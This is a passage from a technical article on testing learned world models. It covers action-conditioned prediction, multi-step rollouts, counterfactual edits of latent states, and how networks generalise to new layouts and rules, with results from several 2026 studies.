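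However, a predictor that ignores the action would incur no penalty, because its error is the same for every action. Wang and colleagues note that ACA alone does not exclude this solution and has to work alongside the rest of the training. A network that passes the search test should therefore still be tested with the simple swap. The planning results show that these networks use actions, since a planner could hardly reach 80 percent with a predictor that ignored them. This places the networks well above the thin end, at least in the scenes they trained on.

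### Rolling forward many steps

In a rollout, the predictor's output becomes its next input, so small errors can add up. After 20 steps east, the robot in the corridor has moved 100 centimetres, but the weak predictor's rollout gives only 20. But if the 20 steps go east or west at random, the robot typically ends up only about 22 centimetres from where it started, so a predictor that ignores the action looks much better than it should.

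Wang and colleagues tested longer plans by having the planner choose all its actions at the start and carry them out without new observations. In the block-pushing task, doubling the plan from 25 to 50 steps cut SMWM's success rate from 81.6 to 33.0 percent, and from 83.0 to 34.4 percent with ACA. The goals were also further away, so the drop does not measure prediction error alone. In the strict version of the two-room task, ACA raised the success rate on 50-step plans from 32.0 to 61.2 percent. Better comparisons between single actions can help with long plans, but they don't reliably make long predictions accurate.

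Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, combined a rollout with an edit of the network's internal state. The network had to carry the edit's consequences forward by itself. Their recurrent network has 192 activations and predicts the motion of two discs that can collide inside a box. Half of its training examples were alternative histories, in which one disc's velocity changed at some moment and everything before then stayed the same.

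1. For 1,024 of these pairs, the researchers subtracted the activations in the original history from those in the altered one.
2. They found the few directions that accounted for most of these differences. Four directions were the fewest that passed their tests.
3. They fitted a simple function that takes the current positions and velocities and the desired change, and returns how far to move the activations along each direction.
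4. They edited the activations once, and then let the network predict 12 further steps without any observations.

They fixed this procedure and its pass marks in advance, and then applied it to three newly trained networks. The figures are the percentages of cases in which the predicted motion met every criterion:

| Network | No collision | Collision in the original history |
|---|---|---|
| First | 86.7 | 91.4 |
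| Second | 100 | 92.2 |
| Third | 71.1 | 97.3 |

The first two networks passed, and the third failed because of the cases without a collision. Random edits of the same size and edits for the wrong disc did not produce the intended motion. The procedure also worked in about 90 percent of cases when the researchers changed a disc's horizontal and vertical velocity together, although neither the network's training nor the fitted function had included such changes.

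Edits to a disc's position show why the controls are necessary. In all three networks tested, the predicted motion met the basic accuracy criterion after these edits, but it also did so after a random edit and after no edit. The shifts were probably too small to make the new path clearly different from the old one.

The velocity results are good evidence of a transition model, because one change to the state led to the right later states, including after collisions. But every action in the experiments was zero, so nobody tested what the network predicts when something pushes the discs. The network predicts how the discs move by themselves from a range of starting velocities, which makes it closer to Andreas's orrery than to a full F(state, action).

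### Accurate prediction without a state to edit

A network may also predict almost perfectly without a state that researchers can change in this way. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained the same kind of transformer on several versions of Othello and on an invented world called Rayworld. In Rayworld, two discs move at constant speed, and each observation is a row of pixels showing where rays from an observer hit them. The networks received only sequences of moves or pixel rows, with no separate actions. Every network closed at least 99 percent of the gap between a trivial guess and the best possible prediction.

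The researchers then changed the state either by editing the activations along a probe's directions or by using an "inverse map", a small network trained to turn a desired state into a complete set of activations for one layer. They scored the next prediction on a scale from −1 (matching the original world) to +1 (matching the edited one).

| World | Linear probe's score (1 is perfect) | Edit along the probe's directions | Edit with the inverse map |
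|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Othello without flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

If discs are never flipped, every game fills the board with the same checkerboard pattern, but in a different order. The square determines the disc's colour, so the network doesn't have to represent the colour separately. The perfect probe only detects which squares hold discs.

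Rayworld is harder to interpret because one kind of edit works. Brodjian and colleagues looked at what each layer would output if it were the last, and found that a rough version of the next row of pixels appears early and becomes sharper in later layers. They suggest that the network shifts recent rows along and refines the result, without computing the discs' positions in space. The inverse map would then work by inserting a rough version of the next row. If they are right, the network predicts very well but is closer to a simple predictor than a detailed one, and even a successful edit does not show that it represents the discs' positions.

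Their explanation, which groups histories as Rosas and colleagues do, is that a network needs to distinguish two histories only if some future input would lead to different observations. With a fixed observer, few such inputs exist. The researchers therefore changed the viewpoint at every step and made the network compute its latent state before it received the next viewpoint. In a version with eight rays, the score for edits along the linear probe's directions rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain disappeared when the last stage of the network had access to the whole history, as the explanation predicts.

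Choosing a viewpoint is a kind of action, so this result suggests that we could train thicker models by making one latent state serve many possible next actions. But the gain was smaller with 128 rays, and the edits had to produce only the next observation, whereas Liu and Chen required 12 steps.

### Changing the behaviour, the layout and the rules

Ghosh varied the share of random actions in the training data from 1 to 99 percent. The data came from expert agents in three small simulated worlds, where several agents had to open two doors in order, cross a space without colliding, or pass each other in a narrow corridor. Random actions break the link between a situation and the agents' usual action in it, which made the corridor data misleading.

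The networks then had to predict what happened when the agents behaved adversarially, which was very different from the training data. Networks trained on more random actions made smaller errors, by a factor of up to about 100. Some networks also received an estimated graph of which variables influence which, and those with better graphs made better predictions. But this association vanished once Ghosh controlled for the share of random actions, and a network without a graph did just as well. The improvement seems to have come from the variety of actions, which also made the graphs easier to estimate.

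The same training did not prepare the networks for new layouts. Ghosh ran them without retraining in three worlds with rearranged layouts and divided each network's error there by its error in the original layout. The median ratio was 1.9 for networks trained with 1 percent random actions and 5.3 for those trained with 99 percent. Random actions expose a network to more of the original layout, but not to positions that exist only in another one.

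The ratio can rise even when predictions improve. If the error in the old layout falls from 4 to 1 and the error in the new one falls from 8 to 5, the ratio rises from 2 to 5. The ratio shows that networks trained on more random actions lose more of their accuracy in a new layout, but it does not show that they predict worse there than the other networks.

In another test, Ghosh kept the layout and changed only a rule for how states change. The ratio stayed close to 1, and Ghosh concludes that unfamiliar positions caused the earlier errors, not a fragile model of the dynamics. But a network with fixed weights has little chance to learn a new rule, so if its predictions stayed equally accurate, the rule probably had little effect during most of the test. A changed world can even be easier to predict. In one layout, a closed door confined the agent, and the best network's error fell to about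 a sixth of its usual value.

A tester should therefore measure how much the change alters the real outcomes before drawing conclusions from a low error. One way is to run the same actions from the same states in the old and new worlds, and score the network only on the steps where the results differ.

The networks that trained on varied actions are fairly thick within their original layouts, since they predict the results of behaviour unlike any in their data. They are much thinner across layouts, where they may depend on what usually happens at particular coordinates. Ghosh notes that a user cannot tell from the model alone which of the two situations a new deployment resembles.
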